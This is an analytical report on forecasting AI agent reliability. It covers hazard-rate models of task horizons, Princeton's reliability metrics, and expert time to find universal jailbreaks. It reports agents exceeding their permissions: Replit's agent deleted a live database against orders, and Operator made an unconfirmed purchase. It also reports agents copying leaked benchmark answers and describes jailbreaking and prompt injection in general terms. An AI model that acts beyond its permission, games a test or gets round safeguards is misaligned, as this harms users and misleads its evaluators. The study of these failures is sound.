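Under the same formula, the horizon at any success rate p is T50 × log2(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32 of T50, the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/700, so each additional nine in the success rate divides the horizon by about ten.

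Ord suggests that a constant hazard might be realistic because a long task consists of many smaller ones. If the agent has to get all of them right and can't repair earlier mistakes, its chance of success shrinks by the same proportion with every step. He drew his curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as the logistic curve, using one adjustable number instead of two. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 0.25 times its 50% horizon, reasonably close to the predicted 0.32.

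The model predicts how much later a higher-reliability horizon will reach a given task length. In Kwa and colleagues' data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord points out that if every horizon grows at the same rate, developers must be cutting the hazard by the same factor at every stage of a task. The ratio between any two horizons then stays constant. The 99% horizon needs about six doublings to reach the present 50% horizon, which takes nearly four years at seven months per doubling, or 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling.

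People don't follow this constant-hazard pattern. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting their mistakes, or that the testers may have differed in ability. A group of mixed ability has a hazard that falls over time even if each member's hazard is constant, because the weaker members tend to fail first.

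### Hamilton's falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard of AI agents is constant. He fitted a Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use for failure times and survival. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^k).

When k is 1, this is Ord's formula. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute.

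Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and 0.37 for METR's human testers. Newer and larger models had lower hazards overall, but he found no relation between a model's size and its k. He cautioned that he was estimating two related quantities from limited data, and that the results for early models, which failed almost at once, were particularly doubtful.

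If an agent's k is below 1, a forecaster who uses Ord's original constant-hazard model will underestimate its chance of success on tasks longer than its 50% horizon and overestimate it on shorter ones. For example, an agent with a k of 0.6 has a 20% chance of success on a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. On a task a tenth as long as the horizon, its chance is 84%, compared with 93% under a constant hazard.

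Hamilton took the falling hazard to mean that agents overcome problems as they go. Ord's point about mixed groups of people suggests another reading, because tasks of the same length also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour on half of the tasks and never fails on the other half. A quarter of all runs fail in the first hour. Only a sixth of the remaining runs fail in the second hour, although the agent's hourly chance of failing on any given task hasn't changed. GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours indicate a good deal of this variation in difficulty, since it always solved a third of them and never solved another third.

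Ord accepted Hamilton's correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well.

It is much harder to choose between the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve, which also has two adjustable numbers. Hamilton found that each curve was the better fit for seven language models, with the logistic slightly better overall. Between 20% and 80% success, the two give nearly equal horizons. At more extreme success rates, their horizons differ by a factor of 10 and then 100, and according to Ord the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it a more plausible account of how agents fail, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

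### A 99% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's original task suite. The constant-hazard curve has only one adjustable number, so it can match only the 50% horizon. The logistic curve can match both horizons with b = 0.58, and the Weibull curve can with k = 0.48.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic | Weibull |
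|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | 289 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 98% | 8 minutes | 22 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

At 80%, the constant-hazard estimate is more than three times too long. At 99%, it is about a hundred times as long as the Weibull estimate. The logistic and Weibull estimates differ by less than a factor of three, but only because both curves have to pass through the same two points. Ord's factor of 20 comes from curves that Hamilton fitted to the results of all the tasks.

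The figures of seven seconds and 2.5 seconds come from the formulas and are not findings about Opus 4.5. Even the 27-minute figure is doubtful. Ord had expected this model to have a k close to the human value, because its 50% horizon was excellent and its 80% horizon only average. Hamilton's full fit instead gave it a k like those of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspected that there is too little data on any one model.

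The scale itself may also be a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that it hardly rises at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent should also do only slightly better on 2-minute tasks than on 27-minute ones, whereas all three curves in the table assume a substantial difference.

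Direct measurement would settle the matter, but it would require many tasks with very few faults. METR would need about 300 tasks per band of task length, as mentioned in the first section, and if even 2% of them were faulty, it would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. Hamilton estimates that it would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks to tell the Weibull and logistic curves apart where failures are very rare.

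METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. Even if that is right, a forecaster still needs to know how far the 99% horizon is behind today. With a doubling time of 3.6 months and the gaps from the Opus 4.5 example, the 99% horizon reaches any given length 22 months after the 50% horizon on the constant-hazard curve, 41 months after on the logistic and 46 months after on the Weibull. If the 50% horizon reached a working week in November 2026, the 99% horizon would reach it in September 2028, April 2030 or September 2030, respectively.

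The delay also depends on which AI model is used to estimate it. GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, so its success rate fell more steeply with task length than Opus 4.5's did. GPT-5's figures give delays of 29 months on the logistic curve and 33 months on the Weibull.

METR's January note sets a 98% success standard for some work where errors are serious and hard to check. At that standard, even the most favourable curve in the table would have limited Opus 4.5 to tasks of about eight minutes. Longer horizons also don't reduce human labour proportionally. The note predicts that an agent that needs help half as often will fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take more human work to fix.

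The tasks may also make agents look more reliable than they are. Witkin's critique of the whole method, *Against the METR graph*, cites Kwa and colleagues' admission that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake. An agent that runs a wrong command in these tests can often try again. If the same command deletes a customer's records in real work, the job has failed, so a hazard rate estimated from the tests would be too low for that job.

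### Forecasts of the 80% horizon

Some forecasters choose the 80% horizon as a compromise between what METR can measure and what users need. The best-known example is AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. AI 2027 argued that the 80% horizon would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before.

The faster-than-exponential forecast was only a few months early in predicting an 80% horizon of four hours. When METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter called β-redex replied in tdo's thread that the forecast line reached four hours by the end of the year. He could not see how any model would reach eight times GPT-5's horizon in the remaining months. He was right about 2025, since Opus 4.5 managed only 27 minutes, but Mythos Preview reached about four hours in early 2026.

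According to Naam, the scenario has AI completing software tasks by November 2026 that take people months, but the 80% horizon extrapolated from the capabilities index is about nine hours. The forecast seemed to be refuted in August 2025 and confirmed the next spring, but neither result was a good guide to its accuracy at the end of 2026.

Forecasts of this type are very sensitive to the assumed acceleration. In the AI Futures Project's later model, one number determines how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes. According to METR's January note, changing this number can move the predicted arrival of the first fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050, and there is little data to estimate it from.

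Records of real work might provide that data. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

These figures support Hamilton's falling hazard. With a constant hazard, doubling the task length squares the success rate, so a 46% success rate on the shorter tasks would imply 21% on the longer ones, well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. If we treat the two bands as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the fitted k is 0.47 for March and 0.44 for October. As in Hamilton's analysis, the agents improved a great deal but k hardly changed.

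The same four percentages give very little information about how fast the 80% horizon grew. With logistic curves fitted to them, it rises from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, an increase of less than a third in seven months. With Weibull curves, it rises from 3 minutes to 10, a threefold increase. A forecaster could conclude from the same data that the 80% horizon is barely growing or that it is doubling every four to five months.

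Naam's analysis of OpenAI's data supports the slower reading. He found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own work grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 35% of those that involved launching them, so a horizon for research as a whole combines tasks with very different success rates.

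### Human reliability as the yardstick

People also fail at long tasks, so requiring AI to succeed 80% or 99% of the time may be too strict. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing agents with METR's human testers instead. A logistic curve fitted to the testers' results gives them a success rate of about 22% on 16-hour tasks, and extending the curve gives about 3% on month-long tasks. By that estimate, an AI system that succeeded on half of all month-long tasks would be far better than the testers.

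The essay defines a model's horizon as the longest task on which the model is at least as reliable as the testers, the point where their two logistic curves cross. GPT-5 was more reliable than the testers on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, about twice its 50% horizon. The testers did better on longer tasks because their success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

This human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continue, the human-relative horizon will reach one month in December 2026, and the 50% horizon will reach it in November 2030, almost four years later.

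The mathematics partly explains the speed. In terms of log-odds, each success curve is a straight line, a − b ln t, and the lines for a model (m) and for people (h) cross where

ln t = (a_m − a_h)/(b_m − b_h).

As the model's slope approaches the human one, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the crossing point moves towards infinity. A small improvement in slope can then increase the horizon enormously. The author therefore also fitted a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity on a definite date. On this curve, AI is ahead of the testers at every task length by September 2026. If people could complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, the date would be April 2027.

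These dates rest on weak data. METR has played down its human success rates because the testers had little incentive to persist with long tasks, so 22% is probably a poor estimate of what a motivated professional would achieve. None of the tasks was close to a month long. The statistical case for the hyperbolic curve depends on which early models are included, as the author acknowledges, and simply extending the trend in the models' slopes gives a date of around 2029. METR's tasks are for one person working alone, whereas month-long projects usually involve colleagues and managers, and companies complete far more than 3% of them.

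September 2026 has passed, and the evidence since then is mixed. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Both tasks call for judgment and differ from the software problems the essay's curves are based on, so these results don't show that its forecast was wrong for software problems.

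Human reliability is a suitable standard for a company choosing between an agent and a contractor for the same job. If the contractor succeeds on 22% of such jobs and the agent on 30%, an 80% requirement would rule out the better option. The standard is less suitable for other uses. A person who is unsure can stop and ask, so an agent that fails equally often but always reports success will cost its owner more. On tasks such as entering the right account number on a payment, people succeed more than 99% of the time, so a forecaster who uses the human standard still needs the part of the curve that METR cannot yet measure.

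## Twelve reliability metrics tracked over two years of AI agents

METR's tests count successes on tasks whose wording and tools stay the same. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tracked reliability over time by repeating tasks, rewording them and making the agents' tools fail. They tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and concluded that accuracy, their term for the mean success rate, rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. If they are right, a forecaster who extrapolates benchmark averages will expect dependable agents too early.

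### Four dimensions and twelve metrics

The team took four dimensions of reliability from the safety standards of other industries. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task. Robustness is how much of its performance it keeps when the wording or tools change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm results.

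The main consistency metric is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, its score for that task is

(2p − 1)²,

and the metric is the average over all tasks. Suppose an agent tries three tasks five times each. It succeeds five times on the first, four times on the second and twice on the third. The scores are 1, 0.36 and 0.04, so its outcome consistency is 0.47. Five failures on a task would also score 1, because the metric treats dependable failure and dependable success alike.

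Two more consistency metrics compare the agent's actions across runs, one by their mix and the other by their order. A fourth measures how much the agent's costs and running time vary.

Prompt robustness compares accuracy on the original instructions, A₀, with accuracy on paraphrases, A₁:

min(A₁/A₀, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, the new accuracy divided by the original. Fault robustness is the same ratio measured when tools fail, and environment robustness is the ratio measured when data formats change.

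For predictability, the testers ask the agent after each task how confident it is in its answer, from 0 to 100. Calibration measures whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5. The Brier score combines the two:

1 − (1/T) Σ (c − y)²,

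where T is the number of tasks, c is the stated confidence as a fraction, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that gives 90% confidence to one right answer and one wrong one scores 0.59.

The last two metrics are compliance, the share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule, and harm severity, which scores how mild the violations are.

Overall reliability is the plain average of the consistency, predictability and robustness scores, and safety is scored separately. Consistency gives equal weight to outcomes, steps and costs, while predictability is the Brier score alone. The Brier score therefore makes up a third of overall reliability, and outcome consistency only a ninth.

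Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents, because there is no agreed list of the requests an agent will receive, the conditions it will work in, or what counts as a failure. An overall score of 0.85 on their metrics is therefore not a probability. They offer the metrics as a first step, just as software engineers counted defects before they had formal models of failure.

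### The tests

Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several pieces of information. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. The team kept only 26 of its 50 tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in the answer keys or instructions of the other 24.

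The researchers ran each task five times, with the models' randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding errors and server load. Users often choose a higher setting to get better answers, so the tests may overstate the consistency users would see.

The prompt robustness metric uses five paraphrases of every task, which OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. The paraphrases are not always equivalent to the original. In one example from the paper, the task is to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One paraphrase names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city.

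For environment robustness, the testers changed date formats, renamed data fields and wrapped the tools' responses in an extra layer. For fault robustness, they made 20% of tool calls fail at first, with timeouts, server errors and similar problems. They left out deliberate attacks.

### Scores by dimension

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's public dashboard, lists 15 agents. Their average accuracy on the two benchmarks ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and their overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. The table compares two pairs of Google models, using scores from Princeton's *Provider* page for Google. The two Pro models are about 11 months apart, and the two Flash models are about 13 months apart.

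| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Outcome consistency | Calibration | Discrimination | Prompt robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| GAIA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.7% | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| GAIA | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.2% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
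| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.8% | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.1% | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| τ-bench | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.8% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

On GAIA, accuracy rose by 26 points a year for the Pro models and 30 for the Flash models, and overall reliability by about 4 and 9 points (on a scale of 100). On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 11 and 20 points a year and reliability by about 6 and 13. A 10-point gain in accuracy therefore came with a gain in reliability of 2 or 3 points on GAIA and 5 or 6 on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues also found that reliability improved more slowly on GAIA, and suggest that consistent behavior is easier to achieve with a fixed set of tools than on the open web.

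In all four comparisons, calibration improved and discrimination worsened. Rabanser and colleagues report a similar split for GAIA across developers. Recent models are better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but no better at identifying which questions they will get wrong. On τ-bench, the team found that discrimination had generally improved, except in Google's models. OpenAI's models fit the general pattern, with GPT-5.2 without extended reasoning scoring 0.57 for discrimination (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) and its successor scoring 0.72 (Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*).

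Princeton's policy submission, *RFC AI Agent Security*, states more bluntly that agents "cannot tell when they are likely to fail". The team's own results are less negative. On its *Benchmark* page for GAIA, 12 of the 15 agents score above 0.7 for discrimination. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most accurate of the 15, has the lowest discrimination score.

The team concludes that outcome consistency remains low. It did rise, however, in all four Google comparisons. On Princeton's tracker, the four agents with the highest overall reliability have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87. Ten of the other eleven score 0.73 or less. The exception, at 0.80, is the least accurate agent, which fails most tasks on every run.

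Agents' steps have become less repeatable, at least among Google's models. On GAIA, the score for consistency in the order of actions fell from 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.61 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents in general choose a similar mix of actions each time but vary the order. Their resource use also varies. GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for resource consistency on GAIA, which means that the standard deviation of its resource use is about half the average.

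Most agents handled faults and changed formats well, but paraphrasing still lowered their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its GAIA accuracy when GPT-4o reworded the questions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash lost an eighth. Rabanser and colleagues found it counterintuitive that agents handled broken tools better than casual rewording.

Agents have come to break the rules less often on τ-bench. The least accurate agent followed all the rules in about 35% of runs, compared with 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 97% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

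### How much of the reliability trend is accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics to be independent of accuracy, but the overall score is not independent of it. The next table uses the 15 agents' average scores on the two benchmarks.

| Score | Lowest agent | Highest agent | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.54 |
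| Robustness | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |

The three dimensions are weighted equally, but predictability varies far more between agents than the other two, so it largely determines how the agents rank. It accounts for about 14 of the 18 points between the most and least reliable agents.

The Brier score rises with accuracy even if an agent gets no better at predicting its own failures. If an agent always reports 100% confidence, each success scores 1 and each failure 0, so its Brier score and calibration both equal its accuracy. Gemini's Flash models behaved almost exactly like this on τ-bench. Their accuracy rose from 59.0% to 80.8%, their Brier score from 0.60 to 0.82 and their calibration from 0.60 to 0.81, while discrimination stayed close to chance. Their better calibration there is therefore no sign that they got better at predicting their own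 failures. GPT-5.5 made real progress, with calibration of 0.89 at an accuracy of 79.5%.

Outcome consistency also depends on accuracy, because an agent that succeeds 80% of the time has less room for mixed results than one that succeeds half the time. The highest possible inconsistency (1 minus outcome consistency) is 4m(1 − m), where m is the accuracy, so it falls from 1 at 50% accuracy to 0.64 at 80%.

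Inconsistency fell by 37% to 50% in the four Google comparisons, but by only 10% to 22% when measured as a share of the highest level possible at each model's accuracy. The first range is more useful to a company that wants to know how often an agent will give different results for the same request. The second better shows whether reliability is improving separately from capability, and it supports the team's view that progress has been slow.

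Comparing slopes exaggerates how far reliability gains lag behind accuracy gains, however, because reliability had less room to improve. The older Flash model had an accuracy near 50% and an overall reliability of 0.73. Averaged over both benchmarks, the newer Flash model closed 58% of the remaining distance to perfect accuracy and 44% of the distance to perfect reliability. For the Pro models, the figures are 45% and 20%.

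An agent can also have perfect results without a perfect reliability score. Suppose a future agent answers every question correctly and with full certainty in every run, however the question is worded. If its steps and costs vary as much as those of Gemini 3.5 Flash, its overall reliability is 0.94. A forecaster who set the readiness threshold at 0.95 would judge this agent unready.

Equal weights can also reverse a comparison. One agent on the tracker has an accuracy of 50.3% and an overall reliability of 0.80, while Gemini 2.5 Flash has an accuracy of 52.8% and an overall reliability of 0.73. The first agent has the higher overall reliability because it scores better on predictability and robustness, but its outcome consistency is only 0.55, against 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A company that needs the same result every time would probably choose Gemini 2.5 Flash.

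### Few tasks and easy faults

τ-bench has only 26 tasks, so small differences in scores mean little. The sample also seems to be smaller than the paper implies. Three runs of 26 tasks give 78 results, and five runs give 130. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 out of 78, and GPT-5.2's 60.3% is 47 out of 78. Neither is a possible score out of 130. The current τ-bench results therefore appear to come from three runs, although the preprint's scores fit five.

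With three runs per task, a task with mixed results always scores 1/9 on outcome consistency. GPT-5.2's score of 0.795 therefore means that 6 of the 26 tasks had mixed results, and GPT-5.5's 0.829 means that 5 did, so the apparent improvement comes from a single task. Mixed tasks fell more for the Google models, from 10 to 6 for Pro and from 8 to 4 for Flash. Compliance is also sensitive to single runs. GPT-5.5 scored slightly worse than GPT-5.2, at 93.6% against 94.9%, because it broke a rule in five runs and GPT-5.2 did so in four.

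Fewer runs also make an agent look more consistent. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0 for consistency, but it averages 0.2 with five runs and 0.33 with three, because a few runs often agree by chance. Scores from different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable.

Several metrics have almost no room left to improve, so they can't show progress. On GAIA, ten of the 15 agents have a fault robustness of 1.00, four others are at 0.95 or above, and every agent's compliance is at least 98%. Including fault robustness in the average flattens the trend in overall reliability.

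The high scores for fault robustness probably reflect the test more than the agents. According to the pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the testing program itself retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. All three retries fail about one time in ten, and only 20% of calls fail initially, so the agent sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what agents encounter in use, and recommend benchmarks that generate new faults and formats automatically.

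### From the preprint to the conference version

The February 2026 preprint covered 14 models, and the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, covers 15. Only nine models are in both. The team added four models from 2026 (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7) and two older Claude models. The main conclusion stayed the same. According to Princeton's tracker, accuracy jumped noticeably for all the new models and reliability improved slightly on τ-bench; on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

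AllMind's *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging*, a summary of press coverage of the preprint, reports that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy for general assistants and a seventh as fast for customer service. It seems to have swapped the two figures, because the preprint found the larger gains in customer service. If the labels are switched, the ratios roughly match those for the newer Google models.

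The outcome-consistency scores in the preprint were wrong. To remove the effect of accuracy, its formula divided the variance of an agent's results on a task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate, and subtracted the result from 1. But it used the sample variance, which estimates a population's variance from a few cases and is larger than p(1 − p) whenever results are mixed. For four successes in five runs, the sample variance is 0.20 and p(1 − p) is 0.16, so the formula gives 1 − 1.25, or −0.25, which the program replaced with zero. Every task with mixed results therefore scored zero, whether the agent had failed once or three times.

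Four readers independently reported the mistake to the team. The corrected formula in effect divides the variance by 0.25, the highest value it can reach across all success rates. This gives a smooth scale but loses the intended adjustment for accuracy.

The error had little effect on overall reliability scores. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.538 for outcome consistency in the preprint, meaning it got the same result in all five runs on 14 of the 26 tasks. The corrected formula would give it between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how mixed the results were on the other 12. Since outcome consistency makes up a ninth of the overall score, the model's overall score would rise by less than 0.02.

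Faulty tasks had a larger effect. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)* give the same model's scores without and with the 24 faulty tasks. Removing them raised its accuracy from 51.6% to 67.7% and its overall reliability from 0.76 to 0.81. The reliability gain is as large as the gain from Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.1 Pro on τ-bench. Most of it came from predictability, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Every model took the same faulty tasks, so the faults needn't create a false trend, but they make it unsafe to compare scores from before and after the removal.

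The team also found that agents could get at the answers to GAIA. An agent's working folder contained a file with the correct answer, and some file paths revealed the benchmark. Agents often went straight to a website that had a copy of the answers. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues' *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the source of the testing software, had already described agents that searched for a benchmark online instead of solving the task.

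The final version blocks these routes. An agent that copies answers looks both accurate and consistent, and more capable agents are probably better at finding copies, so leaks could have steepened the preprint's trends. Other faults worked in the opposite direction. For example, a missing software component made every task with an Excel file fail, which lowers accuracy but counts as perfect consistency.

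The newest model on the tracker is from May 2026, so the trend doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra or other models from the autumn. The DMAIC-Bench results in the first section include GPT-6 Astra, but they don't show whether consistency has improved over time.

### Whether capable agents will be reliable anyway

Reliability metrics add information when agents are imperfect, because two agents with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that the metrics would be redundant for an agent that always succeeds, since it would automatically be consistent and could safely claim to be certain. But they consider this irrelevant to current agents, which are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones as agents improve.

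In the tracker, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of 0.92, so a forecaster who knows an agent's accuracy can already predict its overall reliability fairly well, and a separate trend line for the overall score adds little. The individual metrics are more informative because they can differ from accuracy. On GAIA, for example, GPT-5.5 answers more questions correctly than another agent (62.8% versus 54.7%) but has a lower outcome consistency (0.60 versus 0.76).

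Another objection is that some uses don't need reliability in this sense. Someone who wants birthday party ideas would not want the same list every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can change the weights or leave out metrics that conflict with their purpose. This is reasonable advice for a buyer, but it means forecasters have no single reliability trend to extrapolate.

### Safety and supervision

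Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. They give the example of an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the other 1%. Aviation regulators, by comparison, aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The team therefore wants safety to be a requirement, so that good scores on other metrics can't make up for unsafe behavior.

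Their safety score only partly achieves this. It is

1 − P(violation) × average severity of violations,

where a mild violation counts as 0.25, a moderate one as 0.5 and a severe one as 1. The agent in their example would score 0.99. Keeping safety out of the overall average doesn't change that, because the safety score is itself an average. A user who wants a strict condition would have to look at the number of severe violations instead. GPT-4o also decides what counts as a violation and how severe it is, and the team lists this dependence on an AI judge among its limitations.

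Two incidents from 2025 show the kind of failure Rabanser and colleagues have in mind. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database after its user had forbidden any changes. OpenAI's Operator, asked to find cheap eggs, bought some for $31.43 without getting the required confirmation. The researchers argue that tests of compliance and harm severity would have revealed these weaknesses before release. That is plausible, but they did not run their tests on either product.

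How reliable an agent needs to be depends on whether a person checks its work. The team distinguishes augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where nobody does. A programmer can ignore a bad suggestion from a coding assistant, which helps explain why these assistants became popular while they were still unreliable. An agent that issues refunds without review has nobody to catch its mistakes. If an agent fails on 10% of tasks and a reviewer catches nine in ten of those failures, 1% of tasks end in an uncaught failure. To match that without the reviewer, the agent would have to cut its failure rate by a factor of ten.

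An agent can also handle most requests itself and pass the doubtful ones to a person. How well this works depends on discrimination. Suppose an agent with 80% accuracy receives 100 requests and passes on the 20 about which it is least confident. With perfect discrimination, it passes on the 20 it would have got wrong and handles the rest without error. If its discrimination is no better than guessing, it gets about 16 of the 80 it keeps wrong, so its failure rate is still about 20%.

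Gemini 3.5 Flash, at 0.52 on τ-bench, is close to the second case. Rabanser and colleagues found that only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 benefited even modestly from this kind of selection on τ-bench, although GPT-5.5's score of 0.72 suggests it should benefit too. For a company planning to automate some of its customer service, the trend in discrimination may therefore matter more than the trend in overall reliability.

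## How much effort attackers need against language models

Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their tests, but anyone who releases a language model to the public has to expect them. Some attackers try to jailbreak the model, which means getting it to provide help its developer forbids, such as advice on making a biological weapon. Others use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page, email or file so that an AI agent that reads it acts against its user.

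In the CIFAR-10 tests, an attacker could change each colour value by about 3% of its range. Someone typing into a chat window has no comparable limit and can keep trying until an attack works. Testers therefore often measure resistance by the expert time, number of attempts or money that a successful attack requires.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government organisation that tests advanced AI, concentrates on universal jailbreaks, which are single techniques that override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A universal jailbreak matters more than a one-off success because a dangerous project, such as a long cyberattack, takes many exchanges with the model. If an attacker needed a new jailbreak for each of 100 steps, and each took ten minutes to find, finding them all would take about 17 hours, whereas the attacker would need to find only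 one universal jailbreak.

By December 2025, UK AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. A count of the models experts could break would therefore have shown no progress in two years.

UK AISI measured how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two leading models released six months apart. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model, because an already public attack worked on it, and more than seven hours for the later one, which required a new attack. UK AISI puts the difference at about 40-fold and expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

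It credits the extra protection that several companies had added by improving their safety training, setting up separate programs to monitor conversations as they happen, and putting more work into finding and fixing universal jailbreaks.

Two later measurements concern cybersecurity rather than biology. Both appear in system cards, the safety documents developers publish with a new model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for that model in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version.

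UK AISI tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, over several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards between rounds. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the testers found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each one, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results give no exact time for GPT-5.6 Sol and no new time for biology. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, UK AISI said that it aimed to publish regular editions of the report. By 23 November 2026, UK AISI's red team, the group that plays the attacker, had listed no post announcing a new comparison of expert times.

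### Why two measurements make no trend

A 40-fold rise in six months corresponds to a doubling every 34 days. If the same rise happened again, an expert would need 280 hours, or seven weeks of full-time work, to attack the next model. After another six months at that rate, it would take 11,200 hours, more than five years of work for one person.

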